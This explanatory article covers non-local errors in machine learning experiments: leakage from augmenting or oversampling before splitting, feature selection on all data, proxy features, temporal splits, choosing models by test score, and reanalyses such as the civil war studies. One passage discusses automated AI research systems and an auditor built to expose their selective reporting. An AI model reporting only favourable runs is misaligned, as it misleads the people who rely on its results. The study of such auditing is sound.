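# Non-local errors in machine learning experiments: data leakage, contamination, test-set tuning and unequal baselines

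## What makes an error non-local, and what does a step-by-step check see?

A non-local error in a machine learning experiment is a fault that no single step shows and that can be found only by comparing several steps, several runs, or the project with outside records. The name is descriptive, not an established term. It covers data leakage, where a model is built or tested using information it should not have, and contamination, where benchmark items or close variants of them are in the data a language model trained on or can look up. It also covers selection on test data, where a researcher keeps whichever model or result scored best on the test, and unequal tuning of baselines, where a researcher tunes a new method more carefully than the older method it is compared with. In all of these, each step can be carried out exactly as instructed and the reported number can still be wrong.

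### The pipeline and its three kinds of data

The pipeline of an experiment is its ordered steps: researchers collect data, clean it, choose which measurements to feed into a model, fit the model, evaluate it and report a score. They rarely complete these steps in a single pass. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) describes an exploratory process in which developers try one variant after another and return to earlier steps.

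Many projects divide one collection of examples into three sets. Researchers fit the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions of the model, and should use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version performs. Validation and test files usually have the same format, and the same software functions score both. A file is test data only if nobody has yet used it to decide anything, and a reader cannot determine that from the file itself.

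A test score estimates how well a model will perform on new data. Suppose a classifier f labels photographs of the eye as diseased or healthy. A clinic wants to know P(f(X) = Y), the probability that f gives the right label Y for a fresh photograph X of the sort the clinic will take. This probability can't be computed directly, so the researcher reports the share of N held-out photographs that f labels correctly. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write the same relation in terms of loss, using the average over a finite sample to estimate the average over all the data the model will be used on. The estimate is fair if the held-out photographs resemble fresh ones and had no part in fitting or choosing f. Yang and colleagues call this ideal "non-interference", meaning that the process that produces the model is entirely independent of the data that evaluates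 it. A model already exposed to the test items can score well by recall, in which case the clinic learns little from its score.

### Ten thousand photographs

An example pipeline starts with 10,000 eye photographs, each from a different patient. The first step stores every photograph with three altered copies, for example one mirrored, one slightly rotated and one brightened. Researchers routinely do this, which is called data augmentation, because more varied training pictures tend to make a model more robust. The second step randomly assigns 80% of the resulting 40,000 pictures to training and 20% to testing. Both steps work. The copies have the right labels, the training and test sets hold 32,000 and 8,000 pictures, and no file is in both.

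Each test picture has three siblings, the other versions of the same photograph, and each sibling had a 0.8 chance of landing in the training data. The chance that all three missed it is 0.2³, or 0.008, so with probability 99.2% the model has trained on at least one sibling. Of the 8,000 test pictures, about 64 show an eye that is new to the model. The researcher wanted the accuracy on new eyes, but the score almost entirely measures accuracy on new versions of familiar ones. Baygin and colleagues describe such a value as correctly computed but an answer to an easier question. Repeating the random split does not help, because every repetition has the same fault and the scores will therefore agree with one another.

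The fault disappears if the order is reversed, so that the 10,000 originals are first split into 8,000 and 2,000 and the copying program then runs only on the 8,000. The model still trains on 32,000 pictures, but the test set now holds 2,000 eyes that do not appear in the training set. This fix changes no code within either step, so no line in either step can be identified as the bug. Practical guides therefore give a rule about order. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) tells researchers not to augment before splitting, and *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that splitting data after other processing steps leaks information.

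The example closely resembles a real case. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) reviewed work on a public collection of eye photographs from Faridpur, Bangladesh. One team expanded 5,318 photographs to 21,272, exactly four times as many, before splitting them, and reported an accuracy of 0.961. Another team split first and reported 0.861. Sourav and colleagues also split first and averaged 0.913 over three training runs. The differences between these figures do not measure the effect of splitting late, because the teams used different models and different subsets of the images. Sourav and colleagues warn against ranking the results.

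Copies are only the simplest kind of related records. In an example from *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023), a model predicted a trait of people whose siblings could fall on the other side of the train-test split. Keeping each family on one side lowered the accuracy.

### A definition by what the reviewer receives

A reviewer can spot a local error by looking only at the step that contains it, because no sound experiment contains such a step. For example, the scoring program might divide the number of right answers by the wrong total, or a column that the documentation lists as age might contain blood pressure.

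The theory of distributed systems, which studies networks of computers that each observe only part of the network, has a tool for the other kind. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) writes v_p(h) for the view of computer p after a history h, meaning everything p has learned from its own inputs and from messages. Two histories h₁ and h₂ are indistinguishable to p if v_p(h₁) = v_p(h₂). The computer must then produce the same output in both, even if someone who could see the whole network would want different outputs. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), this fact underlies a central technique for proving that no algorithm can perform a given task.

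Here, reviewers take the place of computers. Let h be everything that happened in an experiment and v_i(h) the material that reviewer i receives. An error in h is non-local for a given set of reviewers if each reviewer's material, taken alone, could also have come from some sound experiment.

In the photograph project, the reviewer of the copying step receives 10,000 photographs, a short program and 40,000 pictures. The reviewer would receive the same material from a careful team that split 12,500 photographs first and then copied only the 10,000 in its training set. The reviewer of the splitting step receives 40,000 pictures and two lists, and would receive the same from a team that had photographed 40,000 patients once each. A reviewer who rejected either step would therefore also have to reject a sound experiment. More skill would not help, because the reviewers don't have the information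 they need to tell the cases apart.

Whether an error is non-local depends on who is checking. A reviewer who leafed through the 40,000 pictures might notice the mirrored pairs, and for that reviewer the error would be local. This is a real possibility with photographs, but much less likely with rows of numbers and no patient column. In the Faridpur collection, Sourav and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of every file and found 464 groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis, 942 images in all. Someone looking at one photograph and its label would have had no reason to suspect a conflict.

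The reviewers could also judge the photograph project by comparing what they hold, since the output of the copying step is visibly the input of the splitting step. In harder cases, they can pool everything they hold and still not know whether the experiment is sound. Suppose one team trains a single model and tests it once, while another trains fifty, tests them all and submits only the best. Both may submit the same code, data and score. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Global Function Computation* (2007) cites a theorem by Yamashita and Kameda that the members of a network can compute a property of the whole network only if that property has the same value in every network that would give them the same views. By the same reasoning, reviewers can't determine soundness from matching submissions, because soundness is a property of the whole experiment and differs between these two teams.

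### Local reasoning and its contracts

Programmers have long handled programs too large to understand all at once by checking one part at a time. In *Local Reasoning Can Help Prove Correctness*, Teodorescu and Parent (2025) define local reasoning as verifying one unit of code in isolation, without knowing where other code uses it or how the units it relies on work internally. Each unit has a contract that makes this possible. The contract's preconditions state what must hold when the unit starts, and its postconditions state what the unit guarantees when it finishes. The reviewer checks the unit's code against its own contract and assumes that the units it calls satisfy theirs. Teodorescu and Parent prove that if every unit passes this check, and no unit depends on itself through a chain of others, the whole program is correct.

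That is encouraging for anyone hoping to review research one step at a time, but it depends heavily on the contracts. If one component produces measurements in imperial units and the next expects metric ones, they may each be correct while the combination is wrong. A mismatch of this type contributed to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. A subtler example in the same article is a function that counts the primes below n by calling a helper named test() on each number and counting how often it returns yes. The helper's contract doesn't state that it returns yes for primes. It may do so, but the reviewer of the counting function cannot assume it, and so cannot complete the proof until someone adds that statement to the contract.

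A contract for the splitting step could have the precondition that the input is a list of files, and the postcondition that every file is in exactly one of two lists, with a random fifth of the files in the test list. The program satisfies this contract. But the experiment also needs no test picture to share its origin with a training picture, which is guaranteed only if no two input files derive from the same photograph. If the contract includes that as a precondition, anyone who checks the copying step's output against it will find the fault immediately.

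Without the line, the outcome depends on the goal the team has written down for the whole pipeline. If the goal is "estimate the accuracy on new eyes", an honest attempt at a proof fails, as it did with the primes. If the goal is "report the share of test files labelled correctly", the proof succeeds, but it certifies a number that nobody wanted. Software has the same weakness. Teodorescu and Parent concede that teams seldom know their full requirements and rarely pass them down completely to the parts.

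The history of the field suggests that the missing property can be hard even to express. For decades, part-by-part proofs struggled with programs in which two names refer to the same cell of memory, so that a change made under one name also changes the value read under the other. *Separation Logic*, a review by Peter O'Hearn, one of the logic's inventors, describes a solution. The logic adds an operator, pronounced "and separately", that lets a programmer state in a contract that two names refer to different cells. Its frame rule then lets a reviewer conclude that whatever a unit does not touch stays the same. Two altered copies of one photograph are rather like two names for one cell, and an ordinary list of files cannot record that they come from the same photograph.

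### Five widths of view

Since everything turns on what the reviewer receives, it helps to fix the amounts.

| Check | What the reviewer receives | In the photograph project |
|---|---|---|
| Step check | One step's instructions, code, input and output | The splitting program, 40,000 pictures, two lists |
| Interface check | The same, plus where the inputs came from and what the team has already used them for | Also a note that the pictures are four versions each of 10,000 photographs |
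| Whole-program check | All the code of the final pipeline, with the path of the data through it | Both programs, in the order in which they run |
| Run-history check | Every run, including those the team left out of its report | Any earlier splits, models and test scores |
| Outside-record check | Records from beyond the project | If the model came pretrained, the list of pictures it learned from |

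A broader view does not always include everything a narrower one shows. A note attached to the test file might record that the team has already scored twelve models on it, while the final code contains no trace of the other eleven. The checks also have different requirements. Software can do part of a whole-program check. For example, Yang and colleagues' tool follows datasets through a program's code, from loading to scoring, without running it. A run-history check requires a log of the runs, and an outside-record check depends on information from people outside the project. Sourav and colleagues also tried RETFound, which another group had pretrained on retinal photographs. They note that its pretraining data may overlap with some of their external test sets, but they did not verify whether it does.

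Checking an experiment as a whole takes time, and reviewing time is running short. The machine learning conference ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or roughly four reviews per submission. For the 2027 meeting, an unofficial table in a post that Hiemstra (2026) shared lists 55,972 submissions. The same number of reviews would average about 1.4 per submission. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) states that if each researcher produces k times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewing capacity stays fixed, the checking available per manuscript falls to about 1/k. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that arXiv, the largest preprint server, has decided to cap individual submissions.

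AI systems that run experiments themselves have a similar effect. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 did a total of 800 hours of research in five days, and the company expects that the bottleneck in such work could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. Some of the evidence needed for that evaluation is not in the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) argue in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that exposing selective reporting by such systems requires the complete experimental history. Their automated auditor, which judged four kinds of fault, was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% with logs and code as well.

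One response is to divide the checking into pieces small enough to share among many people. *Factored Cognition*, a project of Ought, a research organisation that studies machine-aided reasoning, explores whether many small contributions from people or programs "who don't know the big picture" can solve difficult problems. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) makes a less drastic proposal. It accepts that reviewers cannot reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis and would give them a compact map of what each conclusion depends on. The two approaches differ in how much context accompanies each piece of work. Extra context takes time to read, but leaving some out may make it impossible for a reviewer to tell a sound experiment from a faulty one.

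## How does test data leak into training when every step looks correct?

Leakage usually starts with an ordinary step that uses more data than it should, or data that will not yet exist when someone uses the model. In an early and influential paper, Kaufman and colleagues defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target (what the model has to predict) that should not legitimately be available. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship usually raises the test score, but it does not exist in the population that the scientific claim is about.

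Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups. In four, the researcher does not cleanly separate the training data from the test data. In one, the model uses a feature (an input column) that it could not legitimately have. In the other three, the test data do not match the situation that the claim describes. Scientists are more exposed to these faults than contestants in modelling competitions. Competition organisers withhold the test data until the end, whereas a scientist usually has the whole data set from the start, so any step of the analysis can use any row.

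### Training and test data that overlap

The simplest fault is to have no test data. Suppose a clinic fits a model to 500 patient records and then scores it on the same 500 records. Each step looks correct because fitting and scoring both need labelled records, and both receive them. But a model that had only stored the 500 labels would score 100%, so a high score is little evidence that the model works on new patients. A reviewer can discover the fault only by comparing the file used for fitting with the file used for scoring. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a textbook error, but it still appears in published papers. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, includes a 2023 review of 65 medical papers, 27 of which had no split between training and test data.

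Duplicates cause a partial version of the same problem, as the altered copies of eye photographs did. A researcher might merge two public collections of skin photographs before splitting them, without knowing that both drew on the same hospital and that some pictures now appear twice under different file names. To find pictures that ended up in both the training and test sets, a reviewer would have to compare the contents of the files, because the names would not match.

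In tables of numbers, even matching contents may not show that two rows are the same record. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, audited a benchmark of telephone customers and found 22 duplicates among 7,043 rows, identical except for the customer number, which was different in every row. These may be different people with the same contract and bill. Only the customer number can show whether two such rows describe one person or two, and Roy, like most modellers, dropped that column before training because it has no predictive value.

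Leakage can also come from preprocessing, the cleaning and rescaling that researchers do before they fit a model. Suppose a blood measurement is missing for some of 1,000 patients. A program fills each gap with the average over all the patients who have the measurement, and the researcher then sets aside 200 patients for testing. The average is correct, but some training rows now contain a number calculated partly from test patients' data. To find the error, a reviewer must compare the rows used to calculate the average with the list of test patients.

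Statisticians disagree about how much preprocessing is acceptable before the split. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman allow some screening as long as it ignores the labels. Kapoor and Narayanan count any preprocessing of the whole data set as leakage. In Roy's audit, calculating the scale of each column from all customers instead of only the training customers left the average accuracy at 76.69%, which suggests that the simplest kind of leakage can be harmless. Filling in missing values from the whole data set can do much more damage, as it did in several studies of civil war discussed below.

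### A pattern in pure noise

The damage is far greater when a step before the split uses the labels. Genetic studies often have thousands of measurements for a few dozen patients, so researchers begin by keeping the measurements most closely related to the disease, a step called feature selection. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman show what can go wrong with an example in which the measurements are unrelated to the labels, and devmacrile quotes their account in a short simulation program.

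The data consist of 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 predictors for each sample. Every predictor is a random number unrelated to the class, so the true error rate of any classifier is 50%. The researcher first calculates how strongly each predictor correlates with the class across all 50 samples and keeps the 100 with the highest correlations. To cross-validate, the researcher then divides the samples into, say, five groups of ten and, for each group, fits the classifier on the other four groups and tests it on that one. The classifier gives each test sample the class of the most similar training sample. Over 50 simulations, the average estimated error was 3%.

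Someone who checked each step separately would find no error. The selection program ranks the predictors correctly, and during cross-validation the fitting program never receives the ten held-out samples. But the labels of those samples influenced which 100 predictors were selected, so information about the labels reaches training through the list of predictors.

To see how, write the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1, and let x_ij be the value of predictor j in sample i. The correlation of predictor j with the class is then approximately

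r_j ≈ (1/50) Σ x_ij y_i, summed over all 50 samples.

For pure noise, r_j scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Keeping the best 100 of 5,000 means keeping the top 2%, which are the predictors whose correlation happens to exceed about 0.29. Now divide the sum into the 40 training samples and the 10 held-out ones:

50 r_j ≈ Σ(training) x_ij y_i + Σ(held-out) x_ij y_i.

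Selecting predictors with a large total over all 50 samples favors those whose training and held-out parts are both large. The samples are interchangeable, so the ten held-out samples contribute a fifth of a selected predictor's total on average. A selected predictor therefore matches the held-out labels as well, on average, as it matches the training labels. If the researcher had calculated the correlations from the 40 training samples alone, the held-out part would have averaged zero.

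Hastie and colleagues checked this by taking ten samples at random and measuring how the 100 selected predictors correlated with the class within those ten. The correlations averaged about 0.28. At that correlation, a single predictor's averages for the two classes differ by a little over half a standard deviation, which is too little to classify samples reliably. But when all 100 predictors are combined, the training sample most similar to a held-out sample nearly always belongs to the same class.

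The list contains only the names of 100 columns, so a reviewer who receives it has no reason for concern. The reviewer can find the fault by comparing the samples used to compile the list with the samples in each test group. The researcher can fix it by repeating the selection in every round of cross-validation, using only that round's training samples. *Cross-validating model selection* (Fox and Monette, 2026) applies the same reasoning to any model selected or fine-tuned on the whole data set.

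*Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook chapter, describes a reanalysis by Ambroise and McLachlan of patient studies with fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 predictors. Cross-validation after the predictors had been selected gave error rates close to zero, while samples not used in the selection gave rates 15 to 20% higher. In one case the estimated error could still be zero after the researchers scrambled the class labels, which should have left the model with nothing to learn.

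### Customers with parents on both sides

Roy's audit shows how leakage can come from rows that a program has invented. The benchmark describes the customers of a fictional telephone company, of whom 1,869 left ("churned") and 5,174 stayed. A classifier trained on such uneven classes tends to favour the larger one, so researchers often add artificial churners until the classes are equal. The usual method, SMOTE, takes a real churner x_i and a similar churner x_j and creates a new customer at a random point on the line between them:

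x̃ = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ between 0 and 1.

Making the classes equal in size takes 3,305 of these synthetic customers. If the researcher adds them first and then puts 20% of all rows in the test set, each of a synthetic customer's two parents has an 80% chance of landing in the training data, so the chance that at least one lands in the test set is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Roy measured 36.6% among the synthetic customers used for training. Training data also leaks into the test set, because some synthetic customers become test cases that lie between two churners the model trained on.

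A reviewer could spot the fault by checking whether any synthetic row was generated from test rows, but the finished table doesn't record which original rows each synthetic row came from.

Roy trained ten kinds of classifier on 15 random splits, with four versions of the pipeline and two remedies for the uneven classes, for a total of 1,200 fits. The remedies were SMOTE and class weighting, which adds no rows but makes mistakes about churners count for more during training. The main score was F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged customers who churn and recall R is the share of churners the model flags.

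| Remedy and order of steps | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE before the split | 84.0% | 0.839 |
| SMOTE after the split, on training data only | 76.8% | 0.579 |
| Class weighting, columns scaled before the split | 76.7% | 0.572 |
| Class weighting, columns scaled after the split | 76.6% | 0.570 |

Roy's headline figure, a 13.1-point rise in F1, is an average over two remedies, class weighting and SMOTE. The order of steps made almost no difference with class weighting, but F1 rose by 26.1 points with SMOTE.

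Roy attributes this rise to the interpolated customers, but some of it comes from a change in the test data. Adding churners before the split raises their share of the test data from 27% to 50%, and F1 depends on that share. For example, a classifier that flags 60% of churners and 20% of other customers has an F1 of 0.56 when 27% of customers are churners and 0.67 when 50% are. The comparison with class weighting cannot separate the two causes, because class weighting neither interpolates customers nor changes the share of churners in the test data.

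Another score, AUC, does not depend on how many churners the test set contains. It is the chance that a classifier ranks a random churner above a random customer who stayed, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over both remedies, AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.86 when the leaky order replaced the correct one, so the changed mix cannot explain all of the improvement.

Roy found that papers reporting high accuracy on this benchmark rarely give enough detail for readers to tell which order the team used. The most cited of these papers reports 99.01% accuracy after a related form of oversampling, but Roy did not reproduce that study and does not claim that leakage explains its result.

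### A column that gives away the answer

Splitting the data correctly does not prevent leakage if one of the features reveals the label. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted hypertension (high blood pressure) using records of whether patients took drugs for hypertension. Every step in such a study could look correct. A hospital could export one row per patient, a clinician could confirm that the entries are accurate, and a programmer could randomly assign 80% of the patients to training and 20% to testing. No patient would be in both sets, and the model would score equally well on every new random split. But doctors prescribe these drugs after diagnosing the condition, so the model would not have this information for a patient who has not yet been diagnosed.

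A reviewer can find the fault only by comparing when each value was recorded with when the model is supposed to make its prediction. A column name such as "current medication" gives neither time. The reviewer also has to know what the drugs are for. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this type of leakage further because the judgement depends so heavily on the problem. They ask researchers to justify their features from knowledge of the field.

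The same column could be legitimate in a model that predicts strokes among patients already under treatment. Whether a column is legitimate depends on the target and the time of prediction, so a reviewer cannot judge it from the column alone.

### Old machines, new conditions

A test set can also share no records with the training data and contain only legitimate features, yet measure something other than what the paper claims. This often happens when several records come from the same person or machine. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but had images of the same patients in both its training and test data.

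Leave-one-out validation, which tests on a single record and trains on all the others, still leaks test data into training when each person contributes several records. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, this is a sample of 30. If each person contributed 20 segments, the model would train on the other 19 from the person it is tested on.

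In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of leakage on models that recognise damaged bearings from their vibrations. Bearings are the parts that support a rotating shaft. Earlier researchers had found that accuracy fell sharply when they tested on bearings absent from the training data. But reserving some bearings for the test left fewer for training, and a less varied training set also lowers the score. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each trained model fixed and changing only the test set.

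In one experiment, Vieira and colleagues used data from Paderborn University on 17 bearings, of which six were healthy, six had a damaged inner ring and five had a damaged outer ring. Each bearing ran under four operating conditions, which were combinations of speed and load, with 20 recordings for each condition. In each of 20 random splits, they held out some bearings entirely. For the other bearings, they trained on the first three quarters of 15 of the 20 recordings from each of three conditions. They could use all the remaining data for different kinds of test. The table shows the average AUC for three ways of presenting the vibrations to the model. One of these, the envelope spectrum, describes how the strength of the vibration rises and falls.

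| Test data | Raw signal | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Training bearings under a new operating condition | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Further recordings of training bearings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last quarter of the training recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the raw signal, the same model did little more than guess on new bearings but was nearly perfect on further recordings of bearings it had trained on. Vieira and colleagues conclude that it had largely memorised each bearing's sound and label. The leaky tests would also have misled anyone choosing between the three inputs. The envelope spectrum did best on new bearings, but the frequency spectrum did slightly better in the test under a new operating condition, and the three inputs scored almost the same in the other two tests. Results varied widely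 between splits, with standard deviations of up to 0.19, so the exact averages deserve less weight than the size of the gap.

Splitting bearing data by operating condition can put the same bearing in both the training and test sets, even though it looks like good practice because it tests the model at speeds and loads it has not trained on. A reviewer of the splitting program would find that no condition appears in both sets, but would also need to compare the bearings' serial numbers to detect the leak. Factories may not have these numbers, because they often organise their records by sensor position, and the record may not show which bearing was installed there.

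Having the same bearing in both the training and test sets does the most harm when the bearing's identity reveals its label. This was true of the Paderborn data, where each bearing stayed in one state of health throughout. In the University of Ottawa data, each bearing was recorded when healthy and then at two stages of damage. Adding recordings of training bearings to that test data raised AUC by only 0.03 to 0.06, probably because the model could no longer infer damage from recognising a bearing.

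Vieira and colleagues also simulated a case in which they could calculate the best possible accuracy on new bearings, which was 90.3%. Two simple models scored above this limit when the test included bearings from the training data. One was logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, and the other was a small decision tree, which checks at most three yes-or-no conditions in a row. Logistic regression appeared better on that test, but the tree was better on new bearings if the training data included at least four bearings.

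The practice remains common in this field. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split their data at random, nine split by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. Both kinds of split leak, and all 17 papers that used them reported results above 97%. However, the original Paderborn paper reported 98.3% accuracy with an apparently strict split by bearing. Vieira and colleagues tried to reproduce results of this kind and could not.

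### Tomorrow's data and yesterday's test

A random split can also leak data when the model is meant to predict the future. Suppose a company has two years of daily server records and wants a model that predicts failures a day ahead. A programmer puts a random 20% of the days in the test set, so a Tuesday in March may be a test day while the Monday and Wednesday around it are training days. If one fault affected the servers all week, the model has learned about Tuesday's failure partly from Wednesday's records, which no forecaster would have had on Monday.

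The daily records are accurate, and a random split is the default in much of machine learning. A reviewer can see the fault by comparing the dates in the training and test sets with the model's purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan require that a test of forecasting contain no data from before the training period. The random split would be appropriate, however, if the company only wanted to fill gaps in its old logs. In Princeton University's list, reviewers found temporal leakage in 11 of 58 papers on software engineering and in three of nine on running computer systems.

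The last of the eight types is sampling bias in the test data. A team that wants to diagnose autism might reasonably remove all borderline cases while cleaning its data, because their labels are unreliable. It then splits the remaining cases correctly and reports high accuracy. Borderline cases are often the hardest to diagnose, so the reported accuracy is higher than the model would achieve on everyone who comes to a clinic. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study with this fault. To catch it, a reviewer would have to compare the excluded cases with the population named in the paper's conclusion.

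Whether this counts as leakage is debatable. No information about the target has passed to the model, so the definition by Kaufman and colleagues does not obviously cover it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier researchers did not classify sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because, like the other types, it inflates the score through a spurious correlation between features and outcome. For a reviewer, the label matters less than the fact that the fault lies in the conclusion. The autism team could correct it without changing any code, by restricting its claim to clear-cut cases. A reviewer therefore cannot judge whether the pipeline is sound without reading the conclusion drawn from it.

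### Counting the affected papers

In their 2023 article, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, down from 329 in the preprint. By May 2024 their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. They looked for publications in which specialists had documented errors in their own field and added up the papers those specialists had identified, rather than sampling the literature. The article drew on 22 such publications and the list on 41.

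Kapoor and Narayanan describe the count of 294 as a lower bound, for two reasons. Different fields use different names for the same faults, which makes a systematic search difficult. Most of the specialists read only the text of the papers, so they would have missed any error visible only in the code. The running list also omits whole fields, such as research on bearing faults, where almost every paper that Vieira and colleagues examined had a leaky split.

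This evidence does not establish what share of machine learning papers contain leakage. For 21 of the 41 publications, the list omits the number of papers examined. The other 20 found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%, but that figure depends on which fields published a review. The share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in one review of neuroimaging to 17 of 17 in satellite imaging, and a single review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of the 560 papers with problems. Specialists may also be more likely to review a literature they already distrust. Kapoor and Narayanan note that all 22 publications found leakage, but this is less surprising because they were searching for reports of failure.

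An affected paper's conclusion may still be correct. According to the Princeton page, such a failure means that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard, or that the claim holds only in narrower circumstances. Checking whether the conclusion still holds requires correcting the error and rerunning the analysis.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan did this for research on civil war. Political scientists had long used logistic regression to study which countries fall into civil war, with inputs such as national income, poverty and whether the country is a democracy. Several newer papers reported that more complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted wars far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a systematic search. They kept the 12 papers that predicted civil war, evaluated their models on separate data, and had published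 their complete code and data.

Four of the 12 papers contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. All four appeared in leading journals. One team filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two wrongly reused a data set whose missing values had already been filled in, so the error came from a step outside their own code. The fourth included features that were proxies for the outcome.

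Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, by Wang, the complex model's lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The older logistic regression models performed this well even though researchers had designed them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but it helped the complex ones more because they can fit more accidental patterns. An error that seems to affect both sides of a comparison equally can therefore determine which one scores higher, as it did in the simulation with bearings. According to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan found them because the teams had shared everything needed to repeat the work.

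## Why does choosing by test score spoil a result?

The team described earlier trained fifty models, tested them all and submitted only the best. Rerunning shared code, as Kapoor and Narayanan did with the civil war papers, would not expose this problem, because the rerun would give the same score. The problem is that the team used test scores to choose among its runs, most of which readers never see.

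Suppose a team trains the same classifier 20 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. The team tests all 20 versions on the same 1,000 items and reports the highest score, 82.4%, which came from seed 14. A second team decides in advance to use seed 14, trains once, and gets the same model and the same score. If every version has a true accuracy of 80%, both teams report a number 2.4 points too high. The second team was lucky, and with a different test set it could as easily have scored below 80%. The first team would average about 82.4% over many test sets, because each time it would pick whichever seed scored highest on those items.

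### The best of twenty scores

The size of the bias follows from the size of the test set and the number of models. Let p be the true accuracy that all k models share, and n the number of test items. Model i scores s_i = p + e_i, where the error e_i depends on which items the test happens to contain. The standard deviation of this error, called the standard error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points.

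The errors average zero, so no single score is biased. But when the models are equally good, the one with the highest score is simply the one with the largest error. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected highest score is

E[max s_i] ≈ p + m_k × SE,

where m_k is the average value of the largest of k random draws from the standard normal distribution. For 20 draws it is 1.87, so the expected inflation is 1.87 × 1.26, or about 2.4 points.

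| Models tested | m_k | Inflation with 1,000 items | Inflation with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

The first few attempts cause most of the inflation. Choosing the best of five models produces more than 60% of the inflation from choosing the best of 20, and going from 100 models to 1,000 adds less than a percentage point. The 2.4 points from 20 models can still reverse a comparison. A method with a true accuracy of 81%, tested once, would usually score lower than the best of 20 runs of a method with a true accuracy of 80%.

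Validation scores have the same bias. If the team had chosen its seed on 1,000 validation items, the winner's validation score would also be about 2.4 points too high. The team would then test the winner on items that played no part in the choice, where its expected score is 80%, and report that test score instead. Researchers keep a third set of data for this purpose.

The calculation assumes that the models are equally good. If they differ, some of the winner's lead is real and the inflation is smaller. A model that is ten points better than all the others will win on almost any test set, and its score will be close to unbiased. Selection inflates the score most when the models are nearly equal, such as runs of one method with different seeds or slightly different settings.

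The inflation is also smaller if the models make the same mistakes. All 20 answer the same 1,000 items, and they may all misclassify a blurred photograph. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 1.2 points. If the models all failed on exactly the same items, their scores would be identical and choosing the highest would cause no inflation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) is named after this effect.

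Choosing by test score is common, partly because the organisers of some benchmarks withhold the test labels, so researchers tune and report on the labelled data they have. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) finds the practice in widely used software. An official example for PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, scores the model on ImageNet's validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. Other projects report results on the same images and call them the "test" set in their code. Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings hardly changed when they tuned every model on the test data, but that it is unfair to compare a model tuned this way with one tuned on validation data.

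### Learning from earlier scores

The problem is manageable if the team fixes its list of models before it looks at any test score. For k models and n test items, a standard bound then guarantees, with 95% probability, that every score on the list is within √(ln(40k)/(2n)) of the true accuracy. With 10,000 test items, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), this case gives little cause for concern because machine learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 items.

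Researchers rarely work from a fixed list of models. They test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. This adaptive reuse breaks the guarantee for a fixed list, because the test set has influenced which models exist. Suppose a designer sees the scores of earlier models on N items before designing the i-th. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives a worst case in which the gap between test score and true accuracy grows in proportion to √(i/N). For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, √(i/N) is 0.32, or 32 points, before multiplying by a constant. The comparable figure for a fixed list was 2.3 points.

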